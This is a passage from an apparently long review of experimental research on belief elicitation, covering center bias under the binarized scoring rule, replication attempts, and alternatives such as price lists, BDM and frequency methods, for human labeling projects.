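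The other four groups did the same task with different information:

- The calculator group saw everything the full-information group saw. They could also enter their true belief into a calculator, which gave the overall chance of winning for any report and so let them check that honesty was best.
- The no-numbers group knew about the $8 prize and read that accurate reporting gave the best chance of winning it. They could ask for the details of the rule at the end, and one of the 60 did.
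- The description group also read how the two random numbers decide who wins, but never saw any chances of winning.
- The feedback group started with the same instructions as the no-numbers group, but learned after each period what chance of winning their guesses had earned.

The table gives the percentage of false reports. The last two columns split up the false reports for stated probabilities other than 50, leaving out the few that crossed to the other side of 50.

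| Group | All | Stated 50% | Other than 50% | Toward 50% | Toward the nearer end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 | 17.2 |
| Calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| No numbers | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Description | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Feedback, first two periods | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 15.4 |
| Feedback, last two periods | 34.2 | 25.5 | 40.6 | 8.7 | 27.5 |

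When the stated probability was 50 percent, all the groups gave false reports about equally often, between 20 and 26 percent of the time. Some people evidently misread the question or ignored the stated odds regardless of what they knew about the bonus. At the other probabilities, the full-information group gave false reports 52.8 percent of the time and the no-numbers group 20.3 percent. Half of the no-numbers group answered truthfully in all ten periods, compared with 15 percent of the full-information group.

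Most of the extra false reports moved toward 50 percent. Within the full-information group alone, the evidence for center bias is only borderline, since errors toward the middle were more common than errors toward the nearer end with a p-value of 0.058. The comparison between groups is much firmer. Reports that moved toward the middle were about five times as common with the numbers as without them, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand experiments. (Some later experiments with similar designs have not reproduced the effect.)

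The description group is the most useful comparison for a project that does not want to hide its payment rule. Its instructions stated the whole rule, and a participant who was good at math could have worked out the table of chances from them. Yet the group's false-report rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of the no-numbers group. Danz and colleagues doubt that these participants understood their incentives, because the full-information group behaved so differently. They are reluctant to recommend either version because a bonus is supposed to encourage truthful reports, but participants reported most truthfully when they knew least about how it worked.

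In the feedback group, false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two periods to 34.2 percent in the last two, and reached the level of the full-information group within four periods. This supports the main finding, because the same people became less truthful as they learned about the incentives. Danz and colleagues describe the rise as growing center bias, but in their figures for the last two periods, 27.5 percent of the reports for probabilities other than 50 erred toward the nearer end of the scale and only 8.7 percent toward the middle. These two periods contain only about 70 such reports, so the pattern may be noise. It may also come from the feedback, which always arrives after the outcome is known. A person who reported 80 and then sees that the urn was red can tell that a higher report would have given them a better chance of the bonus.

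### Confusion, hedging and risk

Danz and colleagues use three of the rates for probabilities other than 50 percent to estimate why the full-information group gave false reports:

- The no-numbers group had a rate of 20.3 percent without any numbers to react to. This is 38 percent of the full-information group's 52.8 percent, and they attribute it to the task itself, for example to confusion about the question.
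- The calculator lowered the rate from 52.8 to 39.8 percent, which is about 25 percent of the total. They attribute this share to people's failure to combine the two chances of winning into one.
- The gap between 39.8 and 20.3 percent makes up the remaining 37 percent, which they attribute to other features of the incentives. One candidate is hedging, where a person accepts a slightly worse chance in the likely case to be much better covered in the unlikely one.

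The split is rough because the calculator's effect has a standard error of about 7 points. Failure to combine chances could account for anywhere from almost none to half of the false reports. The calculator also helped some people more than others. In the calculator group, participants gave fewer false reports if they scored higher on a short test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles whose first intuitive answer is wrong. Scores did not predict false reports in the full-information and no-numbers groups. Some participants probably did not use the calculator well enough to benefit, which would make the 25 percent estimate too low.

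Several participants distorted their answers on purpose. In a questionnaire after the experiment, one explained that reporting 50 gave a 75 percent chance of winning whichever urn the computer had picked. This participant mostly reported 50 and moved a little away from it only "when I felt daring". Another wrote that they had "erred on the side of caution". Danz and colleagues present these comments as anecdotes, but a survey question gave similar evidence. Only 70 percent of the full-information group agreed that they had always reported their most accurate guess, compared with 85 percent of the no-numbers group.

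These participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict their reports, even though their comments mention caution. At the end of each session they chose between sure sums and lotteries, and Danz and colleagues classed people as risk averse if they valued a 50 percent chance of $8 at less than $4. As the theory of the binarized rule predicts, risk-averse people were no more likely than others to give false reports or to shift toward the middle. The caution in the comments seems to be about the chance of winning itself, since the participants wanted a decent chance in either case.

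The numbers also did harm under the quadratic rule. Danz and colleagues repeated the comparison online with 60 participants who saw their possible earnings for each report and 60 who did not. At probabilities other than 50 percent, the false-report rates were 39.2 and 25.6 percent. (The 39.2 percent can't be set against the 52.8 percent under the binarized rule to decide which rule is better, because one experiment took place online and the other in a laboratory.)

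Under the quadratic rule, risk-averse people should be more likely to shift their reports toward the middle, but Danz and colleagues again found no significant relationship. Two earlier studies, by Hossain and Okui and by Erkal and colleagues, had found that risk-averse people reported worse under this rule. Danz and colleagues had 60 people per group and measured risk aversion with a few choices, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the earlier findings, but it does suggest that risk aversion is not the only cause of center bias under the quadratic rule.

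### Choosing from the table without a question about beliefs

If the incentives themselves move people's reports toward the middle, people should also choose badly when nobody asks them for a probability. Danz and colleagues tested this with 162 participants at the end of an unrelated experiment. Each person chose from a list of eleven pairs of lottery tickets, one red and one blue. The pairs matched what the binarized rule offers for reports from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. For example, one pair had a 96 percent chance of winning $8 on the red ticket and 36 percent on the blue, and another had 75 percent on both. Only one ticket of the chosen pair would count. In one choice the red ticket had a 30 percent chance of being the one that counted, and in the other a 20 percent chance. The instructions did not mention guesses or accuracy and gave no hint about which pair was best.

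When red had a 20 percent chance, the best pair offered a 36 percent chance of winning if red came up and 96 percent if blue did, or 84 percent overall. Half of the participants (50.6 percent) chose a pair with more equal chances and 19.8 percent chose a more lopsided one, so at most 30 percent chose the best pair. When red had a 30 percent chance, 38.3 percent chose a more equal pair and 18.5 percent chose a more lopsided one, so at most 43 percent chose the best pair.

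The best pair is hard to identify because it wins 84 percent of the time and the two pairs next to it win 83 percent, so a participant who doesn't multiply out the chances has little basis for choosing between them. Random error alone could therefore keep most people from choosing the best pair. It would not explain why more than twice as many people erred toward equal chances as toward lopsided ones, although some people may also be drawn to the middle row because of its position.

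The two experiments correspond to the two conditions that Danz and colleagues propose for behavioral incentive compatibility, the property that real people who know the incentives report truthfully:

1. Telling people about the incentives makes their reports more truthful.
2. When people choose directly among the payoffs that a rule offers, most of them choose the one that the theory says is best.

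They call the conditions weak because a rule can satisfy both and still produce many false reports. The first requires only that information about the bonus helps, and the second only that a majority choose as predicted. The binarized rule failed both. In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li had already proposed a stricter, theoretical standard for people with limited reasoning. A designer can check that standard on paper by studying the rule, while checking the two conditions requires an experiment.

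Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, review tests of this kind for many mechanisms, including auctions, voting systems and matching algorithms. They distinguish indirect tests, which examine how people behave inside a mechanism, from direct tests, which examine how people respond to its incentives. Their running example is belief elicitation. They conclude that the most popular elicitation methods are not behaviorally incentive compatible and that the incentives discourage truthful reports. This conclusion is broader than the 2022 paper's, but much of the evidence is the same. The data and code for the review's figures (2024) come from four earlier experiments, their own and those of Offerman and colleagues, Hossain and Okui, and Erkal and colleagues.

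### The size of the shift

In the paper's *Online Appendices* (2022), Danz and colleagues summarize center bias in a single number. They describe the average report q for a stated probability p as a mixture of p and the middle of the scale:

q = (1 - α) × p + α × 0.5.

An α of 0 means honest reporting, and an α of 1 means everyone reports 50 percent. The estimated α was 0.223 for the full-information group and 0.034 for the no-numbers group, a value statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the full-information group, the pull toward 50 percent was stronger for stated probabilities further from it, with an estimated α of 0.149 at 30 and 70 percent and 0.289 at 20 and 80 percent.

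These weights imply an average report of 67 percent when the true probability is 70, and of 71 percent when it is 80. A ten-point difference in probability shrinks to about four points in the average report. Danz and colleagues also fit a formula in which α grows with the distance from the middle. It reproduces both averages, but it can't be trusted beyond the tested range, because for a true probability of 90 percent it gives an average report of 70 percent, lower than the 71 percent it gives for 80.

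The average also predicts individual answers poorly. Almost half of the full-information group's reports for probabilities other than 50 percent were exactly right, and the false ones were often far off. A project that stretched every report away from 50 percent to undo an α of 0.289 would turn an honest 80 into 92.

On the first question in each period of the urn task, the right answer is on the screen and an honest participant only has to copy it, which is unlike labeling. The two later guesses are closer to a rater's work. After seeing a ball or two, participants had to form their own belief about which urn it came from, and unless the ball gave the urn away, they almost never got the exact answer. Danz and colleagues therefore counted reports more than 15 points from the correct probability. When that probability was between 15 and 35 percent or between 65 and 85 percent, 41 percent of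 the full-information group's reports were this far off, compared with 32 percent in the no-numbers group. The full-information group answered exactly 50 percent in 11.6 percent of these cases, and the no-numbers group in 2.9 percent. The harm persisted when people had to form their own beliefs, though it was smaller than on the first question, partly because everyone made more honest mistakes.

### A confidence gap that nearly vanished

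Researchers often use stated beliefs to compare groups or explain choices. To see whether center bias could change such a conclusion, Danz and colleagues repeated Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund's 2007 experiment on gender and competition. In the new version, 142 students from the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked online, adding pairs of two-digit numbers in two-minute rounds. The first round paid 50 cents per correct sum. The second was a tournament that paid $2 per correct sum to the best of four people and nothing to the others. The students chose between the two kinds of pay for a third round. At the end, they stated how likely they were to have come first, second, third and fourth in the tournament, and the binarized rule gave them a chance at a $4 prize for accuracy. One group saw the chances of winning the prize for each possible answer, while the other knew only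 that accuracy gave the best chance.

In the group that did not see the numbers, women put their probability of having come first 15 percentage points lower than men with the same performance, close to the gap the researchers expected from the 2007 study. In the group that saw the numbers, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. An even split across the four possible ranks would put 25 percent on each. In the group that did not see the numbers, men's answers were further from 25 percent than women's. Men who saw the numbers gave answers closer to 25 percent than men who did not.

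The distortion also affected how well confidence seemed to explain who competed. In both groups, men chose the tournament more often than women who had performed equally well. Without the numbers, the gap was 26 percentage points and fell to 15 when the researchers adjusted for stated confidence, so confidence seemed to explain a good part of it. With the numbers, the gap was 36 points before the adjustment and 38 after. A researcher who had only the data from the group with the numbers would have concluded that women were about as confident as men and that confidence played no part in the gender gap.

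The samples were small. The 15-point and 4-point gaps differ by 11 points, with a standard error of about 8, so chance could have produced the difference. Other evidence favors the larger gap. When Recalde and Vesterlund ran the 2007 design with 263 participants and simply asked them to guess their rank, women were 25 percent less likely than men to say they had come first.

Danz and colleagues then tried to reproduce the distortion in a simulation by taking the answers of the group that had not seen the numbers and replacing some of them at random with 25 percent. When they used the average weight from the urn task, 0.223, the confidence gap fell from 15 to about 11.5 points. When they used the formula in which the pull grows with distance from the middle, the gap fell to about 8 points, closer to the 4 they had observed. A project that has measured center bias on one task can therefore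 roughly predict how it will affect a comparison on another.

Danz and colleagues tried to work backward from the distorted answers, but failed. They assumed that the 22 percent of answers closest to the middle were biased and replaced them with predictions based on the other participants' answers and on each person's gender and performance. This produced a gap of 6 points, and replacing half of the answers produced a gap of about 4, both far below 15. They expect more sophisticated statistics to face the same two problems. Someone who honestly thinks all four ranks are equally likely gives the same answer as someone who is hedging, and even if the researchers knew who was hedging, they would still have to guess what that person believed.

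## Whether the finding holds up, and what causes it

Showing payoff numbers on the screen made people in Pittsburgh report less truthfully, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from one research group. Other researchers have since rechecked that group's data and run new experiments, and not all of the new results match the original finding.

### A reanalysis, and a replication with eight people

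Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalyzed the original Pittsburgh data for the Institute for Replication, which rechecks published research. They confirmed the center bias, and it survived their robustness checks, so a mistake in the analysis is an unlikely explanation. But they collected no new data, so they did not test whether other people using a different screen would behave the same way.

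Niklas Lehmann of TU Bergakademie Freiberg set out to collect new data in October 2025. He planned to recruit 140 people at a conference, according to his registry entry, *Replication: Belief elicitation and behavioral incentive compatibility* (2025). They would make five predictions about the UK National Lottery, whose odds anyone can calculate, and only half would get information about the binarized rule. They would also choose directly among pairs of lottery tickets, as in the Pittsburgh test that didn't ask about beliefs. The final sample was 8 people. The entry lists neither a paper nor public data, and no results appear to have been published. Eight people could hardly have settled the question, even if the true false-report rates were as far apart as the 53 and 20 percent in Pittsburgh.

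### Pairs who had to agree on a number

The main challenge comes from new experiments at Ohio State University. In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel point out that in all such tests, a wrong report doesn't reveal its cause. Someone who knows the chance is 80 percent and reports 60 may be hedging, but may also have misread the question or suspected a trick. Healy and Kagel therefore paired participants, who had to enter the same number and could discuss it in a chat window. Anyone who wanted to shade the report had to persuade their partner, and the researchers could read the conversation.

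Each participant saw only one payment method. One group of 122 people used a price list (a series of choices between a bet on the event and a stated chance of the same prize), another 122 used the binarized rule, and 63 got no information about payoffs. They took part over Zoom, received $12 for showing up and could win an $8 bonus. Everyone answered eleven questions alone and eleven in a pair.

Two of the easy questions asked for a probability. One showed a jar with 12 red marbles out of 20, and the other was about a fair coin. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

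| Question | Answered | Price list | Binarized rule | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jar, 60% | alone | 91.7 | 96.6 | 92.1 |
| Jar, 60% | in pairs | 94.8 | 100 | 96.4 |
| Coin, 50% | alone | 91.5 | 84.8 | 93.7 |
| Coin, 50% | in pairs | 98.3 | 93.1 | 100 |

These error rates are far below the 41.5 percent of false reports in the Pittsburgh full-information group. The worst result is for the coin under the binarized rule, where 15 percent of people answering alone were wrong, compared with 6 percent of those without payoff information. Chance could produce that gap in groups of this size. If the gap is real, hedging can't explain it, because the honest answer, 50 percent, is also the safest.

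Two people independently coded the chats for whether a pair tried out numbers to see what they paid or departed from a belief it had stated. Under the binarized rule, they flagged 18 of 61 pairs for at least one of these, including 8 that departed from a stated belief. With the price list, they flagged 5 of 61 pairs, including 3 for a departure. Without payoff information, they flagged none of 31. Each of the 8 pairs under the binarized rule departed from its belief only once, so this happened in 8 of 671 answers. On easy questions, it happened in 1 of 244.

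The counts depend on who codes the chats. Healy's lecture notes, updated in March 2026, describe the same experiment but list 10 pairs who tried out numbers under the binarized rule and one pair who departed from a belief. In an earlier version of the talk, when Healy was the only coder, Healy and Kagel counted a pair as manipulating because one partner had wondered whether they should really enter the correct number. The pair then entered it, and the lecture notes list the same chat as unflagged. Open discussion of false reports was rare on any of these counts.

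The flagged pairs' written comments are more informative than the number of pairs flagged. One pair first reported 90 percent on a question about whether students at another university knew the capital of Australia, then raised it to 100 because the calculator seemed to show a higher chance of winning for that report. They looked only at the chance of winning if the event happened, which rose by about half a point, and overlooked the chance if it did not, which fell by about ten points. Another pair noticed that reports closer to 50 made the two chances more equal, which is the opportunity for hedging, but decided to "go for a big one" instead and entered 85.

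Pairs under the binarized rule tried out numbers for 29 answers, 26 of them on hard or subjective questions. Healy and Kagel conclude that people turn to the payoff calculator when they have no idea what to answer. This is awkward for a labeling project, because confidence ratings are most useful on those questions.

Raters usually work alone, and the chats probably understate how often people distort their reports in that setting. Proposing a false answer to a stranger takes some nerve, and a pair could also agree on a number without writing anything. One pair entered 75 percent for the coin without chatting. Pairs also made fewer errors than individuals on both questions in the table, under every payment method.

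### A bonus that paid people to exaggerate

Healy and Kagel tested whether participants respond to incentives at all by giving another 60 people a bonus that rewards exaggeration. A report of q earned a chance q of the prize if the event happened and 1 - q if it did not. The screen was the same as for the binarized rule, but nobody told the participants which report was best.

For the jar with 60 percent red marbles, an honest report wins 52 percent of the time and a report of 100 wins 60 percent of the time. With an $8 prize, honesty costs 64 cents on average. Even so, 90 percent of people answering alone reported 60, and only two reported 100. Every pair reported 60. The coders flagged 4 of the 30 pairs at some point in the experiment, including one in which a participant spotted the better payoff on another question and persuaded a partner to enter 100. (Healy's lecture notes, which appear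 to cover an earlier stage of data collection, mention only one participant out of more than 30 who brought it up, and a partner who dismissed the idea.)

Healy and Kagel infer that people are not very sensitive to the incentives and seem to dislike lying. If so, the binarized rule does not explain the high accuracy under it, because people were almost as accurate when the bonus rewarded exaggeration. Healy and Kagel also meant the test to confirm the chat method by showing whether people who distort their reports talk about it, but too few people distorted theirs.

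Hedging may be hard to notice. In *Incentive Compatible Experiments*, Healy describes a test with Samantha Stelnicki in which participants could guarantee themselves an even chance of winning by betting on red in one choice and on blue in another, both times from a jar with unknown contents. About 15 percent chose this combination, but most of them did not state that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, and only about 2 percent of all participants appeared to hedge deliberately. In Pittsburgh, however, participants did not have to work out the hedge, because the screen showed a 75 percent chance for both colors as soon as the cursor reached the middle.

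### The follow-up on Prolific

Healy and Kagel then recruited about 500 American adults on Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and compared five versions of the instructions. Two groups saw payoff details on the decision screen, one for the price list and one for the binarized rule. Two more groups read about the same payment methods in the instructions but saw no details while deciding. The fifth group received no payoff information. Each participant also answered three comprehension questions.

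| Group | Participants | Passed the comprehension test |
|---|---|---|
| Price list, details on screen | 99 | 92% |
| Price list, instructions only | 100 | 90% |
| Binarized rule, details on screen | 99 | 86% |
| Binarized rule, instructions only | 101 | 95% |
| No information | 103 | 98% |

The differences among the five groups are larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.015). People without payoff information had less to understand, so their 98 percent is unsurprising. The gap between the two binarized groups is more interesting because both had read about the same rule, and there is no such gap with the price list.

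Healy and Kagel tried to replicate the Pittsburgh experiment and summarize the result as "sensitive to interface". Healy writes more bluntly in his lecture notes that they "really don't replicate" it. In the talk, however, they ask listeners not to say that the Pittsburgh paper fails to replicate, because they changed several features and were testing how robust the result is, not repeating the experiment exactly. So far they have presented this work in slides.

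### Where the designs differ

Each feature in this table could have contributed to the disagreement. The last column shows whether anyone has varied that feature while holding the rest of the design fixed.

| Feature | Danz and colleagues | Healy and Kagel's pairs experiment | Varied separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80% | 50 or 60% on easy probability questions | Yes, in Pittsburgh |
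| Payoff details | Updated as the cursor moves | Calculator on the decision screen | Screen against instructions: yes, in both projects |
| Entering the report | Slider | Typed number | No |
| Size of incentives | Full binarized rule | About half as large | No |
| Working alone | Yes | Half of the time | Yes, at Ohio State |
| Participants | Students in a laboratory | University participant pool, over Zoom | No |

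The true probability may matter most. In Pittsburgh the payoff numbers did harm only when the stated probability was not 50 percent, and a 60 percent question is a weak test of that effect. Under the full binarized rule, changing an honest report of 80 to 70 lowers the chance of winning by 5 points in the likely case and raises it by 15 in the unlikely one. Changing an honest 60 to 50 lowers it by 9 points in the likely case and raises it by only 11 in the unlikely one. Healy points out that every proper rule must be lopsided in this way. Near an honest report, the ratio of the gain to the loss has to match the odds of the event, which are 4 to 1 at 80 percent and 1.5 to 1 at 60. The accurate answers about the jar therefore don't contradict the Pittsburgh result at 80 percent.

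But the true probability can't explain everything. Both experiments included a true probability of 50 percent, where 23.8 percent of reports were false among Pittsburgh participants who saw no payoff numbers, compared with 6.3 percent among Ohio State participants who answered alone and also saw none. Something else must have made the Pittsburgh task harder, such as the screen, the repeated questions or the participants. Healy and Kagel suspect the screen. They suggest that it showed the true odds in small type and that the odds changed from one period to the next.

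They also suspect the slider, which makes it easy to miss the intended number. Imprecise clicking is a poor explanation for the center bias, though, because both Pittsburgh groups used the same slider. The slider could still matter when combined with the payoffs. Someone who drags a cursor sees the two chances change along the way, while someone who types 80 may never look at the chances for 70. Crosetto and De Haan (2022), in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, tested typed entry against sliders and other formats online, but for whole distributions of beliefs, not for a single probability with a bonus attached.

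Healy and Kagel also scaled down the binarized rule so that it would pay as much on average as the price list. This halves both the loss from a false report and the visible reward for hedging. Going from 80 to 70, for example, gains 7.5 points in the unlikely case instead of 15. It is hard to say which way this shifts the reports.

Differences in who took part are the least convincing explanation. Danz and colleagues found that payoff numbers also did harm under the quadratic rule in an online experiment, so the effect isn't limited to the laboratory. It may still depend on how much attention participants give their bonus.

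### Misunderstanding, hedging or distraction

Some misunderstanding is certain, since a fifth of the Pittsburgh reports were false even when participants saw no payoffs. New online data suggest that complex payment rules add to it. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule with asking people for the probability without a bonus. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from their research center, reports that people under the binarized rule took longer, found the task harder and made systematically larger errors. Being good with numbers did not prevent this. The comparison changes both the bonus and its explanation, so it can't show which of the two caused these effects.

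If misunderstanding is the main problem, raters in a labeling project should give confidence ratings that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, including on items where the honest answer is 50 percent. Raters who fail a comprehension test should do worse, and better instructions should help. A rater who misreads the payoffs may even exaggerate, like the pair who went from 90 to 100 because they looked only at the chance of winning if they were right.

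Deliberate hedging should produce a more specific pattern. Confident raters should shift their answers toward 50 percent, the most confident should be the most tempted to do so, and raters whose honest answer is 50 should still say 50. The shift should appear only once raters know the payoffs, and understanding the payoffs better won't necessarily remove it. The main pattern in Pittsburgh fits this, as do some participants' comments and the direct choices among lottery tickets there. Healy and Kagel's chats are evidence against hedging as a general habit, but they are weak evidence about how one person responds to two unequal payoffs, because they come from people working in pairs, with smaller incentives and mostly different questions.

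Another possible explanation is distraction, where the payoff numbers draw raters' attention away from the question. If so, moving the numbers from the decision screen to the instructions should repair most of the damage, even though raters have the same information. Two results fit this explanation. The Pittsburgh group that read the full rule but never saw the chances of winning was about as truthful as the group given no details, and on Prolific more people passed the comprehension test when the details of the binarized rule appeared only in the instructions. The first result fits hedging equally well, because people who haven't worked out the chances can't hedge against them. Simple distraction should also have caused extra errors at 50 percent in Pittsburgh, but it didn't, so the numbers there seem to have drawn people toward the middle rather than merely confusing them.

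Healy and Kagel have suggested that payoff details distract people on easy questions but may help them concentrate on hard ones. This matters for labeling, where the answer is never shown on the screen, but their evidence is thin. When pairs had to update a probability after seeing one marble drawn, 73 percent of those without payoff information were wrong, compared with 60 percent under the binarized rule and 54 percent with the price list. These gaps have standard errors of at least 10 points. On another question that many pairs got wrong, the average score of a spinner, pairs without payoff information did best, with 18 percent wrong, compared with 46 percent under the binarized rule and 28 percent with the price list. The harder guesses in Pittsburgh are also evidence against the suggestion, since payoff numbers made people less accurate there too.

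The disagreement makes little difference to the layout of a labeling screen. Healy and Kagel recommend explaining the payment method in the instructions, telling people that truthful answers maximize their expected earnings, and leaving the details off the decision screen. The Pittsburgh data support the same layout. The causes matter more when choosing a fix. Clearer instructions can reduce misunderstanding, but a rater who hedges on purpose may need a different payment method or no bonus at all.

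## Simpler payments, coarser questions and no bonus at all

The best-known alternative for raters who hedge under the binarized rule is the price list. A project can also pay for correct guesses, ask for confidence in less detail than a number from 0 to 100, or pay a flat fee with no bonus for confidence. All of these except the flat fee require items whose answers the project can check, and preferences with no correct answer need other methods.

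### Betting on the label or on a known chance

In a price list for the medicine example, row 1 offers the rater either a dollar if the label matches the expert's answer or a 1 percent chance of a dollar. Row 2 offers the same bet or a 2 percent chance, and so on up to 100. The rater chooses one option in every row. A computer then picks one row at random, and the project pays out the option the rater chose there. A rater who is 80 percent sure should bet on the label in every row below 80 and take the stated chance in every row above it. The number of the row where she switches is her confidence rating.

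The auction form, called BDM after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, doesn't use a price list. The rater states a number, say 80, and the computer draws another between 0 and 100. If the draw is 80 or lower, she gets the bet on the label. If it is higher, say 93, she gets a 93 percent chance of the dollar. This pays the same as a price list on which she switches once, at 80.

Suppose she is 80 percent sure but switches at 70. If the computer draws row 75, she gets a 75 percent chance of the dollar instead of a bet she thinks has an 80 percent chance of winning it. The false report changes nothing in rows outside the seventies, so it can only hurt her. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) shows that honesty then requires only monotonicity, meaning people never choose a random payment that is worse in some rows and better in none. Under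 the binarized rule, reporting 80 gives her a better chance than reporting 70 if the label is right but a worse one if it is wrong, so she has to combine her belief with the lottery's odds to see that honesty is her best choice.

The recent theoretical paper *Belief Elicitation Using Binary-Choice Lists* extends this comparison to methods that infer beliefs from pairwise choices among bets. It proves that no method can elicit the same information under weaker assumptions than binary-choice lists need, and that under broad conditions scoring rules need assumptions at least as strong.

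The price list's weaker assumptions can still fail. A rater may dislike betting on her own judgment because its odds are unknown, and switch to the stated chance at 75 percent although she believes her label is 80 percent likely to be right. Her answer to every row is honest, but her switch point understates her belief. She may also treat the whole list as one big gamble. A report of 80 then gives her a 98 percent chance of the prize if the label is right and 18 percent if it is wrong, while a report of 70 gives her 95.5 and 25.5 percent. The two chances are equal only at a report of 0, where she always takes the stated chance and wins half of the time. Hedging under a price list should therefore make reports too low across the whole scale instead of pulling them toward 50.

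The incentive is also weaker. For a belief p and a report r, the overall chance of winning is

(1 + p²)/2 - (r - p)²/2.

A ten-point misreport costs half a percentage point of winning chance, compared with a full point under the binarized rule with the same prize.

Experimental support for the list is mixed. Healy cites Holt and Smith (2016), who had participants update a probability after seeing a signal. Answers were most accurate with the list, and the BDM form also did better than the binarized rule. But Brown and Healy (2018) found that participants answered a list truthfully only when each row appeared on its own screen and in random order. On a single screen, they seem to have treated the rows as one decision. Separate screens for a hundred rows are impractical, so Healy still recommends the list. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, he suggests having people type a number and allowing only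 one switch.

### The cost in comprehension

The argument for honesty under a price list is short, but it helps only raters who understand it. Burfurd and Wilkening (2021), in *Cognitive heterogeneity and complex belief elicitation*, compared BDM with reports that earned no bonus. They first sorted participants into two groups, using a task in which people who don't reason with probabilities end up choosing clearly worse options. Both groups then reported beliefs in easy and hard problems. With BDM, errors differed less between easy and hard problems than without a bonus, which suggests that people thought harder about the difficult ones. But the gap between the two groups was wider with BDM. A project that pays this way may therefore get more accurate reports from raters who handle probabilities well, but little improvement, or even lower accuracy, from the others.

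In a follow-up experiment, however, scores on tests of reasoning and of willingness to think hard strongly predicted errors about equally with and without BDM, so general ability doesn't seem to be what makes the method harder for some people.

Practice questions make a large difference. In an earlier study, *Experimental guidance for eliciting beliefs with the Stochastic Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism* (2018), the same researchers found that when they dropped the quiz before the experiment, accuracy fell significantly and many more people gave answers at the ends of the scale. They also found three common formats of BDM equally accurate, though one was much faster to run. Hao and Houser (2012), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, compared stating a number with a "clock" version, in which the stated chance rises step by step as in an auction and the participant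 decides when to stop. The clock gave more accurate beliefs if enough participants were naive about the method. It takes time on every item, so it suits a short test better than a batch of several hundred labels.

### Prizes for an exact or nearly exact guess

The simplest bonus pays a fixed sum if the rater's label is right. This gives her a reason to choose the answer she thinks is most likely, but it doesn't show how likely she thinks it is. Asking about a batch of items provides that information. Suppose a rater has labeled 20 items and feels about equally sure of each. The project asks her how many of the 20 match the expert's answers and pays a prize only if her guess is exactly right.

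Schlag and Tremewan (2020), in *Simple Belief Elicitation*, call this the frequency method. They show that for n independent cases with the same probability p, the best guess is b out of n when p lies between b/(n + 1) and (b + 1)/(n + 1), so a guess of 16 out of 20 places the rater's belief between 76 and 81 percent. This holds for anyone who wants the prize, whatever their attitude to risk. No payment based on such a guess can guarantee a narrower band.

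Here a rater gains nothing by hedging toward the middle. A rater with a belief of 0.80 has a 21.8 percent chance of the prize if she guesses 16, 20.5 percent if she guesses 17, and 0.2 percent if she guesses 10. Under the binarized rule, she still has a 75 percent chance if she reports 50.

Schlag and Tremewan tested the frequency method against BDM with 84 participants per group. Participants estimated how others had played a game in which it pays to cooperate only if one's partner does too. The frequency group guessed how many of 20 others had cooperated, and the BDM group reported the probability that a random participant had. In the BDM group, 27 percent answered exactly 50 percent, while only 5 percent of the frequency group guessed 10 out of 20. Reading the instructions and answering took an average of 162 seconds with BDM and 56 seconds with the frequency method. Confusion seems to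 explain some of the 50 percent answers under BDM. Among participants who got every question wrong on a short test of cognitive reflection, 45 percent gave that answer, compared with 22 percent of the rest. On average, though, the two groups' estimates were about equally accurate.

In labeling, the method requires the cases to be independent, which they aren't if the rater has misread a guideline that affects the whole batch. Converting a count into a probability also assumes that people's beliefs about counts follow the binomial formula, the standard rule for how many successes to expect in n tries. Healy cites work by Leo and Stelnicki showing that these beliefs don't follow it.

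If the quantity being estimated is a percentage, a project can pay raters whose guesses fall within a set distance of the correct answer. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2025), Chan, Charness and colleagues showed people a grid of 100 black and white squares, in one condition for only a quarter of a second. Participants then stated the probability that a randomly chosen square was white and earned 3 dollars if they were within three percentage points of the correct answer. The researchers chose this payment partly because complex methods such as the binarized rule can bias reports.

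A labeling project could pay the same way for predicting the share of 100 previous raters who chose answer A. The best report is then the center of the most likely narrow range, which can be far from the average needed for a soft label. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 70 percent chance that 95 percent of people prefer A, and a 30 percent chance that only 40 percent do. Her probability that a random person prefers A is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 40 = 78.5 percent, but her best report is 95. The method also fails for a single label, which is either right or wrong. If those outcomes count as 100 and 0, and a rater wins when her report is within three points of the outcome, she should report 100 for any label she thinks is more likely right than wrong.

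### A few bands, or permission to skip

A price list with rows at 60, 75 and 90 percent sorts beliefs into four bands, and the rater makes three choices instead of a hundred. The project loses less precision than the 0 to 100 scale suggests. In Schlag and Tremewan's experiment, 88 percent of the BDM reports about the game were multiples of five, so people were already using a coarser scale. If beliefs are spread evenly over a 15-point band, replacing each with the midpoint adds random error with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Erkal and colleagues found average errors of about 10 points under the binarized rule, even though participants could see the contents of the urn. Bands don't remove the temptation to misreport, and a rater near a boundary loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong side.

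The coarsest version lets raters skip items they are unsure of. Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment for this in *Double or Nothing*. The project's organizers hide some known-answer items in the batch and choose a confidence threshold T, above which raters should answer. Each rater starts with a base sum. A skipped known-answer item leaves it unchanged, a right answer multiplies it by 1/T, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. With T = 0.5, each right answer doubles the sum, which gives the paper its title.

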